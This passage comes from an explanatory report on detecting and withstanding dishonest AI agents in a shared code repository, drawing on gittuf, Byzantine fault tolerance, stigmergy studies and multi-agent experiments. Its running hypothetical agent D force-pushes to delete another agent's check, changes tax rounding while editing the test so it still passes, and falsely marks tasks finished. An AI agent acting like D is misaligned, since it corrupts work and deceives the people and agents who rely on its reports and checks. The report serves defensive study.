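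With gittuf, every push adds an entry to a "reference state log" stored in the repository. The entry gives the name of the ref and the hash of the commit it now points to, and the agent that pushed signs it. The entries form a hash chain, as Git's commits do. If D follows the rules of gittuf when it rewrites the branch in case 1, the log looks like this:

| Entry | Signed by | Content |
|---|---|---|
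| 1 | B | Main branch points to 41f0 |
| 2 | A | Main branch points to 9b2d |
| 3 | C | Main branch points to c83a |
| 4 | D | Entries 2 and 3 are no longer valid |
| 5 | D | Main branch points to 5e17 |

A's commit is no longer on the branch, but the log shows that it was there and that someone used D's key to remove it. The log contains the commit's hash but not its files, so the files can be recovered only if someone kept a copy. Anyone can use the hash to confirm that the copy is genuine.

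If D moves the branch without adding an entry, the branch no longer matches the log. If D deletes entries 2 and 3, the log no longer matches the copies that A, B and C hold.

The log records what happened, and a separate policy determines what each agent may do. The policy lists the trusted keys and which of them may change each branch, tag or file. It can also require several signatures. For the billing program, it might let only B's key change the tax calculation but require signatures from two keys for any change to the main branch. D would then need another agent to sign an approval. Each approval names the branch, its current commit and a hash of the files that should result, so D can't reuse an old approval to return the branch to an earlier state.

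The policy is signed too, and changing it can require several owners' signatures. This is a form of authority, but no single agent or server has to hold it. In a workspace like the billing program, the four users could each hold one of the owners' keys.

When B fetches new work, gittuf verifies it in three steps:

1. It checks that the log consists of the entries B already had, followed by new ones.
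2. For each new entry, it finds the policy that applied at the time.
3. It checks that a permitted key signed the entry and that any required approvals are present.

B doesn't have to trust the server for any of this. According to gittuf's *Design Document*, any developer who can pull from the repository can verify that everyone followed its policies. So one honest agent that checks is enough to detect a violation, even if all the others ignore it.

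An agent with permission to push can also repair the damage. It adds a log entry that cancels the forbidden push and every later push to the same branch, then adds a new commit with the last valid files. It cancels the later pushes because they may build on something malicious, and their authors can reapply the work afterwards. An agent that looks only at the files would see this repair as someone undoing other agents' work, so agents should read the log before reacting.

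Yelgundhalli and colleagues measured the overhead on the repositories of Git itself and Kubernetes, a large system for running software on many machines. The extra data increased storage by 0.70% to 3.62%. Verifying a push took at most 0.59 seconds on average, and under a tenth of a second without rules for individual files. The delay adds up for an agent that has many pushes to check. With file rules, checking 1,000 Kubernetes pushes took almost seven minutes, a long wait at the start of every session. An agent could avoid this wait by storing the last entry it verified where the other agents can't change it.

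The evidence that gittuf stops attacks is less direct. The researchers went through seven past incidents, including the one at PHP, and concluded from gittuf's design that it would have protected against all of them.

gittuf also has limitations that matter for AI agents. An agent that doesn't use gittuf adds no log entries, so its changes to a branch are missing from the log until a gittuf user next pushes to that branch. A new agent has to get the first set of owners' keys from a reliable source. And a server can withhold the newest entries and commits together, leaving an agent with a history that is out of date but consistent. Yelgundhalli and colleagues set this problem aside because human developers also talk by email and chat and would soon notice. Agents that communicate only through the repository would need another channel to exchange the hash of the newest log entry. Exchanging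 hashes would also help them catch a server that shows them different histories.

### When several agents share one identity

So far, each agent in the billing program has had its own key. In practice, an AI agent often works under the name of the person who started it. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026) describes a project in which agents helped turn a mathematical proof into a form that computers can check. Early on, agents running on developers' machines used those machines' Git credentials and didn't mark their commits as made by an agent. The developers set up separate identities and labels only later. Of the project's 2,778 commits, 788 (28.4%) are explicitly marked as involving an agent.

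A log can be complete and still not show who made a change. *Five Primitives* notes that when an agent uses a person's credentials, every later log looks the same as if the person had acted. If A and D both run under one developer's account, the server log for case 1 will name that developer for both A's check and its removal.

Labels on commits give some evidence of which agent made a change. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) reports that some coding agents list themselves as a commit's co-author, fewer list themselves as its author, and others add a line such as "Generated by: Claude". But *Agent or Human?* (Horikawa, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that these labels are optional. Users of Claude Code can replace the label with any text, and users of Cursor can turn it off. A missing label therefore doesn't mean that a person wrote the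 commit, and because the label is ordinary text, one agent could add another agent's label to its own commit.

Horikawa and colleagues tested whether a commit's author can be identified from the commit itself, using 7.8 million commits with the author labels removed. Agents wrote much longer commit messages than people. In a typical repository, the median was 73 words for Claude Code and 10 for humans. Given one commit by an agent and one by a human, the best detector picked out the agent's about 86% of the time. But agents had made only 5.9% of the commits, so at best about a third of those it flagged came from agents. Horikawa and colleagues conclude that detectors can help people choose which commits to review, but can't replace a record made at the time of the commit.

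In a shared workspace, it is more useful to know which agent made a change. In *AgenTag*, Ghaleb (2026) trained a program to identify which of five coding products wrote a pull request, again with the labels removed. It scored 0.96 out of 1 on a measure that counts both missed and mistaken identifications, and 0.84 when rare products counted as much as common ones. Nearly all the information came from the descriptions and commit messages, and the code added almost nothing.

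Style is a weak basis for accusing an agent. D can write its messages in A's style, and neither study tested agents that were trying to imitate one another. If A and D are two copies of the same product, their styles may not differ at all.

### What separate keys would settle

The obvious remedy is to give each agent its own identity, and recent guidance largely agrees. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends a lasting ID for each agent, linked to a named person responsible for that agent. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) favours credentials that identify both the user and the agent, so that logs record who authorised an action and which agent carried it out. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds that an agent should not be able to transfer its credentials to another.

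If each agent signs its work with its own key and the group rejects anything unsigned, D can no longer commit in A's name or blame its forced push on a shared account. This holds only while the keys stay private. An agent that can read every file on a shared machine may be able to read the others' keys, so the keys have to stay outside the workspace, for instance in a separate service that signs for each agent.

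A signature shows which key approved a commit, not necessarily who wrote the code. Suppose B and D work in the same folder, as members of a Claude Code team may. D changes the rounding rule but doesn't commit it. B finishes its own task, commits everything in the folder and signs. The history now attributes D's change to B, even though nobody forged anything. Separate working copies prevent this, and B can also guard against it by reading the full list of changes before signing.

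A key also doesn't identify a continuing individual. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability, treats this as an advantage, because outsiders can verify that a key authorised an action without deciding whether "the same" AI persists from one moment to the next. But it limits what the other agents can infer. One model with one set of instructions may have used key D on Monday, and another may have used it on Tuesday. The group can trace both days' commits to the same owner, but can't assume that Tuesday's agent knows why Monday's agent removed the check.

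Several keys can also belong to one owner. If D's user runs a fifth agent, E, then D and E can satisfy a rule that requires two signatures by approving each other's changes. The agents need to know who owns each key before they count two signatures as independent approvals.

Most importantly, a signature doesn't show why an agent made an edit. D's key on the forced push is equally consistent with deliberate harm and with an order to allow returned goods. The instructions that would settle the question may be in records that the other agents can't see. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) describes this split in records for agents that act on outside services. The affected service sees the harmful actions, while the company that supplies the model has the detailed logs linked to a customer's account, and neither can easily match its records to the other's. In the billing program, A could ask D's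 user for the instructions if D's key leads to a named person.

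## What do traces in the workspace reveal, and how can they mislead?

Agents in a shared workspace can learn a lot from the traces others leave, such as code, status notes and claims on tasks. But traces can be false or out of date, and an honest agent can leave traces that look suspicious. Notes about the work are usually easier to fake than the work itself, so an agent should check them against what it can observe directly. Even accurate traces show little about why an agent acted.

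### Coordinating without messages

In 1959, the French entomologist Pierre-Paul Grassé proposed the word "stigmergy", from the Greek for "sign" and "work", for the way termites coordinate to build a nest when none of them has a plan of it. One termite drops a pellet of mud containing pheromone, a chemical signal, and the pellet prompts a neighbour to drop another nearby (Paredes García, 2026, *Ledger-State Stigmergy*).

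Heylighen (2016), in *Stigmergy as a Universal Coordination Mechanism I*, extended the idea from insects to agents in general. This account has four parts, which also fit the billing program:

- The agent is whoever acts. Here, A adds the check on negative quantities.
- The medium is whatever holds the result, here the shared repository.
- The trace is the lasting change, here the new check.
- The rule links the trace to a further action. If C's instructions are to write a test for any check that lacks one, A's check prompts C to write a test.

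A influences C without the two ever exchanging a message, and D can do the same. If D adds an empty test that always passes, C's rule no longer applies, and nobody tests the check.

### Why markers are cheaper to fake

Some traces are the work itself. A half-built column prompts termites to complete it, and a half-written function can prompt an agent to finish it. Other traces, called markers, are separate signals about the work, such as an ant's pheromone trail, a claim on a task, a lock on a file or a note that something is finished.

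A false marker takes no more effort to write than a true one. D can mark a task as done with one word, whether or not it has done anything. Faking a working currency converter is harder, because other agents can run it and see whether it works. Markers are useful because they save other agents from inspecting the work, but for the same reason a false one can go unnoticed for a long time.

Case 2, in which D changed the tax rounding and edited B's test to match, supports only part of this argument. B's test works as a marker because the other agents take a pass to mean that the tax calculation meets the requirement. D made it a false marker, but corrupting the calculation took an equally small edit, so faking a marker isn't always easier than spoiling the work.

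Agent B can see the difference if it runs the calculation itself and compares the result with the written requirement, but running the test only gives it a pass. D can leave the false marker with little effort, and the marker gives B a reason not to look further. The requirement is also a written trace, so if it is in the same workspace, B has to make sure that D hasn't edited it.

Markers can be wrong even when every agent is honest. *Instant Software Factories* (Jiang and Lysenko, 2026) describes about 30 coding agents that maintained a security tool and coordinated only through the traces they left on GitHub. In 15 days, the project marked 450 reported problems as fixed. At least 25 of these fixes (5.6%) were wrong or incomplete, but nobody reopened the original reports. Testing the software revealed faults that the "fixed" markers didn't show, and new reports, mostly from agents assigned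 to hunt for bugs, identified 22 of the 25 within a day after the faulty fix was merged.

Agents also wrote 40 of the 58 pull requests that changed the project's automated checks, and seven of these loosened the checks. Jiang and Lysenko found no evidence of intentional gaming, and humans reviewed the changes. An agent that finds a weakened test, as B would in case 2, therefore has reason to investigate but not yet to accuse anyone.

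A claim can also mislead if an agent reserves a task and never does it. Paredes García, writing about software agents that coordinate through blockchains, suggests that agents put down a deposit when they claim a task and that claims lapse after a deadline. The billing program could use deadlines without deposits. If D claimed the tax calculation on Monday and did nothing, another agent could take it over on Tuesday. Pheromone evaporates, but a digital trace normally stays until someone removes it, so without a deadline the claim could block the task indefinitely.

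### False trails and fading

Algorithms and robots modelled on ants often use artificial trails, so an attacker can disrupt them by laying false trails. *When Ants Attack*, an early study of this problem, examined a network routing method inspired by foraging ants and warned that attackers could exploit the feedback such systems rely on.

*Hacking the Colony* (Aswale, López and colleagues, 2022) measured the effect of false trails in a simulated colony of 1,024 ants. An ant that finds food lays a trail of food pheromone on its way home, and others follow it. The saboteurs lay the same pheromone where there is no food, and honest ants can't tell the difference. The saboteurs are drawn to one another's false trails and strengthen them, until the trails surround the nest and the honest ants circle there without finding anything.

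Without saboteurs, each ant collected 21.74 pieces of food on average. When 32 saboteurs, about 3% of the colony, laid misleading trails, honest ants collected an average of 0.14 each. Aswale and colleagues point out that faulty ants could lay such trails by accident, so a misleading trail doesn't prove malice, even if it starves the colony.

The damage depended on how quickly the false trails faded. When they never faded, four saboteurs were enough to cut the harvest to 5% of normal. When they faded five times as fast as honest trails, 128 saboteurs did about as much damage as 32 had done at the normal rate.

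However, the researchers made only the false trails fade faster. Agents that can't tell true traces from false ones would have to make both fade faster, and would lose useful information. In the billing program, a claim can reasonably expire after a day, but the written requirement on rounding has to last.

Aswale and colleagues also gave honest ants a second pheromone to warn one another about bad trails. An ant lays more of it the longer it follows a trail without finding food. Where the warning is stronger than the food pheromone, other ants ignore the trail. Under attack by 32 saboteurs, the warning pheromone with the best settings raised the harvest from 0.14 to more than 8 pieces per ant, still well below the normal 21.74. With poor settings, the ants doubted good trails as well.

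The warnings failed when saboteurs made up half the colony and their trails never faded, because the warnings faded faster than the honest ants could renew them. A saboteur could also put a warning on a good trail. The simulations didn't test the defence against this, because only honest ants laid warnings.

### Checking traces against direct observation

Real ants don't always follow a trail that contradicts their own experience. *Combining social and private information* (Freas, Buehlmann and Spetch, 2026) describes an experiment on a giant tropical ant in which researchers moved the pheromone to a path that did not lead to food. Most inexperienced ants followed the pheromone, but most experienced ones went where they had found food before. *Conditional Use of Social and Private Information Guides House-Hunting Ants* (Cronin, 2013) reports that trails strongly influenced ants choosing between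 equally good new nests, but had no effect when they led to a kind of nest the ants strongly disliked.

An AI agent that starts each session without memory is more like the inexperienced ants. It has no earlier experience to check a status note against, so it has to gather its own evidence by reading and running the code.

Researchers have tried two versions of this defence in robot swarms. The robots send each other messages instead of leaving trails, but they must also decide whether to trust information they didn't collect themselves.

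In *A blockchain-based information market to incentivise cooperation in swarms of self-interested robots* (Van Calck, Pacheco and colleagues, 2023), 25 simulated robots carry items between two places and tell each other which way to go. One saboteur giving directions that were 90 degrees off halved the number of items the others collected. The researchers then made the robots sceptical, so that they accepted a direction only if it was close to their own estimate or if two robots had sent similar ones. Sceptical robots collected almost twice as much as trusting ones under attack, but less when there was no attack, because waiting for confirmation delayed useful corrections.

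Confirmation by a second robot has the same weakness as a rule that requires two signatures, because two saboteurs can vouch for each other.

The robots in *Byzantine Resilience at Swarm Scale* (2023) go further and accuse a robot whose report contradicts what they see. They are tracking a moving target that is visible only within a certain distance. Suppose that distance is 2 metres, the target moves at most 0.1 metres per second, and a report of its position is 5 seconds old. The target can then have moved at most half a metre, which gives two tests:

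- A robot less than 1.5 metres from the reported position should see the target. If it doesn't, it accuses the sender.
- A robot more than 2.5 metres from the reported position should not see the target. If it does, it accuses the sender.

Between 1.5 and 2.5 metres, an honest report is compatible with either observation, so the robot can't draw a conclusion. Agents that share a workspace must similarly allow for time. If D reported at noon that all tests passed and B finds one failing at one o'clock, B should check whether another agent changed the code in between. D's report is false only if the test fails on the version that D tested.

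### Four agents with a shared store

Language-model agents readily use traces left by other agents, even when nobody has told them that other agents exist. In *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*, Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues (2026) gave four agents short arithmetic tasks and a store where they could save named values. The instructions described the store as a place for an agent's own intermediate results and didn't mention other agents.

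Two of the agents each had half of a calculation. In one run, the first had to add the digits of 861298, the second had to add the digits of 659838, and both had to report the product of the two sums. Neither had the other's number, so they could succeed only if each found the other's result in the store. The other two agents had separate tasks that they could complete alone.

The researchers tested nine models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. In the original set-up, agents running four of the models read each other's entries in nearly every run. Agents running a fifth model did so in about half the runs, and those running the other four rarely or never did. A second researcher rebuilt the experiment from a written protocol, and both sides exchanged hashes of their files before comparing outcomes, so that neither could change its data unnoticed. The second researcher found the same general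 pattern with the original instructions, but less coordination with new wording.

Further tests showed what the coordination depended on. In each, agents running OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did 50 runs in each of the two laboratories:

| Condition | Runs in which both agents with half a calculation succeeded |
|---|---|
| Shared store, with a reminder to check the workspace again before submitting | 49 and 47 |
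| Shared store, without the reminder | 1 and 0 |
| Separate private stores, with the reminder | 0 and 0 |

The private stores looked the same to the agents as the shared one, so the lack of sharing must have caused the missing successes. Removing the store had the same effect on the smaller GPT-5 Nano, which fell from 15 successes in 49 runs to none in the original laboratory. The reminder mattered because agents usually looked at the store at the start, when it was still empty. Agents that have to notice interference may need a similar instruction, since they would miss any traces left after they last looked.

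The private stores also provided evidence about intent. GPT-6 Astra's agents wrote down intermediate results in all 50 runs, whether the store was shared or private. They would probably have written the notes in the shared store for themselves anyway, though an observer who saw only that store might conclude that they were messaging each other. Agents in an ordinary workspace can't make this comparison, so they should be cautious about inferring a plan from one agent's use of another's notes.

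In one run, two agents with separate tasks both saved their results under the name "eighth_term", and the second agent's 77 replaced the first agent's correct answer, 52. Someone looking only at the store could mistake this accidental overwrite for sabotage. The first agent was able to work out the answer itself, so when it read the entry, it noted that "the cached 77 is incorrect" and submitted 52.

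The two agents that depended on each other had no such check, since nothing in either agent's own task would have let it spot an error in the other's half. In another test, the researchers put the missing results into the store before the run, without indicating who had written them. Agents running all four models used these values, and both agents reached the right final answer in at least 96% of valid runs. The values were always correct, so the experiment doesn't show how often agents would accept a false one.

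Abrahamsson and colleagues recommend giving each agent a separate store unless sharing is intended, and recording who wrote each entry in any shared store. Such a record would have explained the 77, and would at least let an agent see whose unverified number it was using.

### A swarm reconstructed from a wiki

The evidence is harder to interpret when nobody designed the workspace for an experiment. From late May to early July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI evaluation coordinated through an unrelated public wiki for German-speaking software developers, where they wrote thousands of pages. In *The Mechanics of a Swarm*, Lütje (2026) reconstructed their activity from 14,591 saved revisions, without access to the agents' instructions or OpenAI's internal records.

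The user names in a revision history can greatly overstate the number of participants. The revisions carried 3,103 user names, but Lütje estimated that they came from about 876 separate runs of the evaluation, and other methods of reconstructing the runs gave roughly 800 to 1,400. To decide who had written what, Lütje counted only the text that each revision added, because earlier agents might have written the rest of the page.

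The history also left out everyone who only read. The wiki's operator later published a server request log containing 7,254 names, 2,578 of which had neither saved a page nor opened one for editing. In a shared codebase, an agent that reads another's notes before acting on them may be just as invisible in the Git history.

The request log still couldn't show whether reading had influenced anyone. Many agents adopted shared labels for their entries. Among newcomers whose first page had no such label, 40.2% of those who later adopted one had previously requested another page that contained one, compared with 31.7% of those who never adopted one. Lütje at first took this as evidence that the labels had spread from agent to agent, but withdrew that interpretation. A request doesn't prove that the page arrived or that the agent used it, and agents already inclined to use labels may have requested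 different pages from the others. Agents running the same model with similar instructions can also arrive at the same format independently.

The same caution applies to suspected collusion. If C and D make the same wrong change to the rounding rule, C may have copied D, or both may have misread the requirement. A log showing that C opened D's commit before making its own change would make copying more plausible, but wouldn't prove it.

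Lütje also found no robust link between coordination and documented progress on the evaluation's questions. Heavy traffic between agents is therefore poor evidence that they gained anything from it. Coordination may still have helped, because the records of progress were incomplete and contained no verified scores.

### A log of claims and locks

The wiki's agents left traces in whatever form they chose, but agents using grite, Sarkar's coordination tool, record their claims and progress in a standard form. Each log entry includes the agent, the time and the type of action, such as claiming a task or marking it finished. Entries have hashes and optional signatures, much like Git's commits. Git stores the log separately from the project's files, and agents exchange it through the same server or copies they use for the code.

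An agent claims a task by taking a temporary lock on it. It can renew the lock while it works and release it when it finishes. If the agent crashes, the lock expires. The log records all of this, including refused requests for a lock. Ordinary Git history would miss most of it, because a claim that leads to no code never becomes a commit.

Sarkar tested how much this helped by having up to 32 agents choose from a common pool of tasks. Some had no means of coordination, some had locks, and some had locks and a shared record of which tasks were finished. With 32 agents, the results were:

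| What the agents could use | Completed work that repeated a finished task | Conflicting edits | Different tasks finished per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 78% | 410 | 2.33 |
| Locks | 64% | 138 | 3.84 |
| Locks and shared record | 0% | 48 | 8.00 |

Locks alone did little to prevent repeated work. They stop two agents from doing a task at the same time, but after one finishes and releases the lock, the next has no way of knowing the task is done without the shared record.

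These agents were simple scripts, not language models, and their tasks were abstract units instead of real code. The experiment shows how the mechanism works, but real coding agents might benefit much less. The scripts also followed the rules, and grite can't force an agent to respect a lock. If A has locked the tax calculation, D can still edit it.

Sarkar argues that ignoring a lock at least leaves evidence in the log, though nobody has yet measured how reliably it does. If D bypasses grite, the other agents can still find out that D edited a locked file by comparing A's lock in the log with D's commit in the Git history. But if D's copy of the log was out of date, it may not have included the lock.

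The shared record also allows a kind of sabotage that the experiment didn't test. Agents avoid repeating work by skipping any task the record lists as finished, so if D falsely marks the rounding fix as done, A, B and C will all skip it. Uncoordinated agents would waste a lot of effort, but one of them might do the fix anyway. A group that relies on such a record therefore needs some agents to check finished tasks, as the bug-hunting agents did in Jiang and Lysenko's study.

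## How many dishonest agents can a group withstand?

A group of agents is sure to agree on one version, whatever its liars do, only if it has more than three times as many members as liars. Four agents can withstand one liar, but three can't. Signatures relax this limit only if messages always arrive within a known time. Agreement means that all honest agents hold the same version, which may still be a bad one. The group can vote on whether a version is good, but a vote adds little if the voters are copies of one AI model and make the same mistakes. Some groups of language models have done well with more than a third of their members working against them, but on questions that each agent could check for itself.

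### Three agents and one liar

A shared record of finished work helps only if every agent sees the same record. If agents keep separate copies and tell each other what has changed, a dishonest agent can report different changes to different agents. Computer scientists call this equivocation.

Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982), in *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, described the difficulty as a story. Several generals surround an enemy city, communicate only by messenger, and must all attack or all retreat, but some of them may be traitors. The problem comes down to one general, the commander, sending an order to the others, the lieutenants. A solution has to meet two conditions:

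- All loyal lieutenants obey the same order.
- If the commander is loyal, they obey the order that the commander sent.

In the billing program, suppose A announces how to round tax, and B and C then tell each other what they heard. D is not involved yet. Either A or C may be lying, and B doesn't know which:

| Message | If C is lying | If A is lying |
|---|---|---|
| A tells B | Round to the nearest cent | Round to the nearest cent |
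| A tells C | Round to the nearest cent | Round down |
| C tells B what A said | "Round down" | "Round down" |

B doesn't see what A tells C, and everything B does see is the same in both columns. If C is lying, A is honest, so B has to round to the nearest cent. B can't tell the two situations apart, so it has to do the same when A is lying. But in that case A has told C to round down, and B reports the opposite. C can't tell which of them is lying, so by the same reasoning it has to round down, and two honest agents end up with different rules. Further messages don't help if the liar sticks to its story. Decentralized Thoughts' *Byzantine agreement is impossible for n ≤ 3f* (2019) gives an informal version of the result, in which two of three parties accuse each other without proof and the third can't decide whom to trust.

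Larger groups have the same problem. Suppose some method let six agents withstand two liars. Three agents could then use it by each playing two of the six roles. One liar among the three would control only two roles, so the three agents would withstand one liar. That is impossible, so six agents can't withstand two liars. In general, a group needs at least 3f + 1 members to withstand f liars. That means four members for one liar, seven for two and ten for three. Until Pease, Shostak and Lamport published *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults* in 1980, people generally assumed that three computers could cope with one faulty one.

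### Four agents and one liar

With D in the group, A announces the rule to B, C and D, and each of them tells the other two what it heard. Each then has three reports of what A said and follows the majority. If there is no majority, it keeps the old rule.

Suppose D is the liar and A has told everyone to round to the nearest cent. B hears "nearest" from A, "nearest" from C and "down" from D, so it rounds to the nearest cent, and so does C. Now suppose A is the liar and says "nearest" to B but "down" to C and D. All three pass this on truthfully, so each has one report of "nearest" and two of "down", and the honest agents still agree because they all round down.

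When B hears "down" only from D, it can't tell whether D misreported A's message or A told D something different. B can safely follow the majority in either case, so a group could use this method for months without finding out which member is dishonest.

### Why quorums have to overlap

Castro and Liskov's *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (1999) describes a faster method for real networks, where messages can arrive late or not at all. Several computers each keep a copy of the data, and a change takes effect only after a quorum, a set number of the computers, has confirmed it. A file system run this way was only 3% slower than an ordinary one.

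The 3f + 1 bound follows from how quorums overlap. Take a group of n agents that includes up to f liars:

1. The liars may never answer, so the group can't wait for more than n − f confirmations.
2. If two conflicting changes each get n − f confirmations, at least n − 2f agents must have confirmed both.
3. A liar may confirm both changes, but an honest agent confirms only one. The conflict is therefore impossible if every overlap includes an honest agent, which requires n − 2f to be larger than f.

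So the number of agents, n, has to be larger than 3f, where f is the number of dishonest agents. With four agents and one liar, D, a quorum is three, and any two quorums share at least two agents, at least one of whom is honest. D can ask some agents to confirm "nearest" and others to confirm "down", but the two rules can't both get three confirmations, because an honest agent confirms only one. With three agents, a quorum would be two. A and D could confirm one rule while B and D confirmed the other, and only D would know about both.

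The bound depends on the number of agents that may lie, regardless of how many owners they have. If D's user also runs a fifth agent, E, the group has to allow for two liars, and five members are too few for that.

### What signatures change

If agents sign their messages, three agents are enough, provided that messages arrive on time. If A has signed only "nearest", C can't convince B that A said "down", because C has no such message with A's signature. If A signed both rules, B and C can exchange the signed messages and see the contradiction. Both then keep the old rule and can prove that A equivocated.

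Lamport and colleagues showed that a method using signed messages can withstand any number of liars. With f liars, an order may have to pass through a chain of f + 1 messages, so the method takes longer as f grows. Decentralized Thoughts (2021) adds that this result applies only if the agents needn't prove the outcome to anyone else. If three of four agents lie, a newcomer who asks what the group decided will get three false answers and one true one. Outsiders can rely on what most members sign only if a majority of the members are honest.

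Timing matters as much as signatures. Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer (1984), in *Consensus in the Presence of Partial Synchrony*, worked out how many faults a group can withstand when messages may be late. Their results and earlier ones give this picture:

| Delay of messages | Without signatures | With signatures |
|---|---|---|
| Never exceeds a known limit (synchronous) | At least 3f + 1 agents | Any number of liars |
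| Has a limit that nobody knows, or that holds only from some unknown time on (partially synchronous) | At least 3f + 1 agents | At least 3f + 1 agents |
| Has no limit (asynchronous) | No guarantee, even if one agent merely stops | No guarantee, even if one agent merely stops |

The results for unlimited delays apply to methods that make no random choices.

Signatures don't lower the number in the middle row because they can't show why an agent is silent. B may be slow or refusing to answer. The other agents have to be able to continue without B, so the quorum argument applies whether or not they sign their messages.

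AI agents in a shared workspace probably belong in that row too, since one may reply in seconds while another works on a task for hours. They could set a deadline and treat anyone who misses it as faulty, but they would exclude honest agents that were slow. Castro and Liskov warn that an attacker can exploit such a rule by delaying honest computers until the rest exclude them. On a shared machine, D might delay honest agents by using up the processor. A group that may contain one liar is therefore safest with four agents, even if they all sign their messages.

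A group can also prepare for both kinds of timing. *Synchronous Consensus with Optimal Asynchronous Fallback Guarantees* (2019) shows that a method that uses signatures can withstand s liars when messages arrive on time and a smaller number, a, when they don't, if and only if a + 2s is less than the size of the group. So six agents could withstand two liars when messages arrive on time and one when they're late. These methods make random choices, so they avoid the limit in the last row.

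### The same version can still be wrong

Lamport and colleagues wanted to prevent a few traitors from making the loyal generals adopt a bad plan, but didn't define one. They proposed that the generals share their opinions reliably and then take a majority vote, so that a few traitors could change the outcome only if the loyal generals were almost evenly split. They also pointed out that a faulty input device may supply meaningless values, and that their method ensures only that every computer uses the same values.

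Castro and Liskov's file system has the same limitation. A dishonest user can write garbage to a shared file, and every honest computer will store it. Castro and Liskov suggest restricting what each user can change. All honest computers revoke a user's access at the same point in the sequence of changes, so the user can't keep writing through a computer that hasn't processed the revocation.

In case 2, D can submit its new rounding rule and the edited test through the normal process. All four agents confirm that this is the next version and store it. The agreement has worked, since no agent lied about which version is current, but every copy of the program now undercharges tax.

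Agreement still helps the others investigate. If B finds that the program charges 19 cents of tax on a 99-cent item, A and C can repeat the calculation on the same files. Without agreement, they might test a different version and conclude that B was mistaken.

### Voting on whether an edit is good

Suppose five agents review D's rounding change, and each has a 30% chance of missing the flaw. The majority misses it if at least three reviewers do. If their errors are independent, the chance of exactly three misses is 13.2%, of four 2.8% and of five 0.2%. The total is about 16%, roughly half the risk with a single reviewer. If the reviewers always make the same errors, the majority misses the flaw 30% of the time, which is no better than a single reviewer. With fifteen reviewers, the chance of a majority miss falls to 5% if their errors are independent and stays at 30% if they all err together.

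One dishonest reviewer can cancel the benefit of group review, even if the honest reviewers are independent. If D is one of the five and always approves its own change, the flaw gets through when at least two of the other four miss it, which happens about 35% of the time. Relying on one honest reviewer would be safer. With two dishonest reviewers, the flaw gets through 66% of the time.

The group could instead require everyone to approve. The flaw would then get past five honest, independent reviewers only 0.2% of the time, and 0.8% of the time if D was one of the five. But D could block every edit it disliked, and a single false alarm from an honest reviewer would block a good edit.

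Quorum-based methods also need failures to be independent. Castro and Liskov assume that computers fail independently, and recommend giving each one different software, a different administrator and a different password, so that one attack can't take over all of them. Even separately written software may not be enough, because developers often make similar mistakes, as *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (2020), a blog post about their paper, notes.

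Copies of one AI model have more in common than two developers do. When Anthropic started 30 agents at the same time to build a game together, 18 chose the same name for a Git branch, "mvp-game-loop". The agents ran on the same model and had similar instructions. Independent choices would very rarely match this often, because so many names are possible. In another experiment, agents were free to build anything impressive, and over half chose one of two kinds of program. Those with similar projects ran into similar failures.

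This shows that running a model 30 times can be very different from asking 30 independent agents. It doesn't show how often copies of a model miss the same flaw, because a branch name isn't a judgement about code. But if one copy misreads the requirement on rounding, the others may well misread it the same way. Anthropic expects agents to vary more in practice, where they have different backgrounds and run on different models. A group could measure how independent its reviewers are by giving them edits with known flaws. Two independent reviewers who each miss 30% of the flaws would both miss the same flaw about 9% of the time, so a much higher figure would suggest that they aren't independent.

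A vote can also fail because only one agent knows the decisive fact. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts they all had favoured the worse option, and the facts that favoured the better one were divided among them. After a discussion, groups running Anthropic's Mythos 5 model voted for the better option in about 85% of trials. Groups running the other models did so in only 17% to 36%, although a single agent with all the facts was nearly always right. If only B has read the requirement on rounding, B could easily lose a vote against three honest agents who have seen every test pass.

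### Language models often fail to agree

The theorems show that a suitable method exists, but language models don't necessarily follow one when they simply talk to each other. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) gave each agent a random number from 0 to 50 and asked the group to settle on one of them. No agent had any reason to prefer one number to another. In each of up to 50 rounds, agents proposed a number, explained their choice and voted on whether to stop.

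Even with no liars, the groups succeeded in only 41.6% of 600 runs. Groups of four succeeded more often than groups of sixteen (46.6% against 33.3%). With Qwen3-14B, the larger of the two models tested, the success rate was 75.4% when the instructions didn't mention liars and 59.1% when they warned that there might be some, although every agent was honest. The warning also doubled the time the groups needed.

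The researchers then added between one and four liars to a group of eight honest agents. The success rate fell further, mostly because the groups ran out of time. They rarely stopped with an invalid result. The liars had to send every agent the same message, but a saboteur that only wants to delay the work may not need to send different ones.

Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, tried a similar game with 15 honest agents, enough in theory to withstand seven liars. The liars' task was split evenly between pulling the honest agents towards high numbers and pulling them towards low ones. The researchers then added a filter from the classical theory that discards a fixed number of the highest and lowest proposals before an agent sees them. For example, if the proposals are 2, 22, 23, 24 and 49, discarding one from each end leaves 22, 23 and 24.

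In one test, the filter discarded six proposals from each end, however many liars there were. Each percentage covers ten runs:

| Liars | Agreement without the filter | Agreement with the filter |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 100% |
| 2 | 30% | 100% |
| 4 | 20% | 100% |

The agents did much better when a simple program did part of the work, even though it overestimated the number of liars. The filter kept working with more liars than the theorem allows for, but Anand and Pappas don't take this as a refutation of the theorem, because their liars proposed extreme numbers, which the filter removes. A cleverer liar could propose numbers within the honest range.

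Both studies used small models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). Current models are much stronger and may agree more easily. The filter also needs proposals that can be put in order, so it could be used on estimates of how long a task will take, but not directly on competing versions of a file.

### Groups with a dishonest majority

Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025) report in *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* that a group of language models can withstand far more than a third of its members being dishonest. They had seven agents answer school mathematics questions, exchange answers and revise them. Even when six of the seven were "malicious", a group in which every agent could talk to every other got nine of ten questions right.

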